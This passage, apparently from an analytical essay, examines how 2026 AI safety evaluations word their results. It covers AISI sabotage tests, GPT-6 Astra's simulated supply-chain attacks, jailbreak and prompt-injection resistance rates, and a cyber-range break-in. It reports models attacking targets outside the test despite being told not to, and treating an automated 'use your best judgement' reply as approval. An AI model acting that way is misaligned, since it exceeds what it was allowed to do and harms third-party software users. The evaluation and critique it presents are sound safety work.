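OpenAI has begun to apply conditions before release. According to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI restarted a large paused training run on 28 August 2026, after new safety and security requirements were in place. The GPT-6 Astra system card says that the model also had to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use it as a coding agent, and that OpenAI paused internal work that didn't comply with the new safeguards. These are the kind of development controls that Feakins and colleagues ask for. A developer that lists such controls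 still has to argue that they reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

### How evaluators worded their results in 2026

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. Another model simulated the company, playing the user and inventing the output of the software tools. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. They describe this as "initial evidence against" one of the models, a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.5, having tendencies that would lead it to sabotage research. They add that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident of not being caught, or in response to a trigger they hadn't tested.

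This wording claims no more than the test supports. The summary of findings would be more useful with a number of trials and an upper confidence bound, but the design makes these hard to calculate. The simulating model could rewind a conversation and try another approach, for instance after a refusal, so one scenario could produce several related branches. Two of the four models also often refused the work, which left them no chance to sabotage it, so a bound on sabotage should count only runs in which the model did the work. The judge program flagged a few runs, and reviewers who read a sample of these found only false alarms.

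Outputs from the preliminary version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases when it did not write out its reasoning and 17.1% when it did. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task. If being asked to alter another model's values makes a model suspicious in tests, the same request would probably make it suspicious in real use, so the test would still be representative.

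A second AISI evaluation shows how much a result depends on the configuration. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave it simulated cybersecurity tests to see whether it would attack targets outside the test. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the evaluators switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity, to see what it would attempt without them.

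Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people build on, in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have recognised the simulation.

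The 29.2% therefore applies only to Astra without its classifiers, in that simulation, with those instructions and that automated reply. It doesn't estimate how often the released product completes such attacks. If the classifiers stopped 99 attacks in 100, the rate would fall to about 0.3%, and if they stopped half, it would be 14.6%. A safety case for the released product would need a separate test with the classifiers on.

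The two newer models ranked the other way round in OpenAI's own simulation, which used tasks from the company's internal coding work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. If the tasks were independent, the 95% upper bound on Astra's rate of flagged behaviour would be about 0.08%. So Astra misbehaved about half as often as Sol during ordinary coding work and more than four times as often in AISI's cyber simulations. Both results can be correct, so OpenAI should name the test when it summarises its findings as "better aligned than Sol".

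The GPT-6 Astra system card meets some of Kaur's requirements. It gives 95% confidence intervals for tests with fixed jailbreak prompts, half of which came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in training. For attackers that adapt over several messages, it reports how often the model resists all n attempts, for different values of n. These rates are much more informative than an average. For example, the card reports an average resistance of 99.79% per query to malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

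The card also states that its jailbreak tests target the model without OpenAI's production safeguards, and that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts don't represent ordinary traffic. The figures therefore describe one layer of protection, and a claim about the whole product needs further evidence.

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI had spent five months building it and had not expected any model released that year to break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is 78%. AISI said the results show only the models' minimum capabilities.

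That lower bound also applies only to the configuration tested. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models' safeguards were off, one of Windows' main protections for passwords was disabled, and nobody was defending the network. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so the 78% applies to an easier network than the one AISI meant to build.
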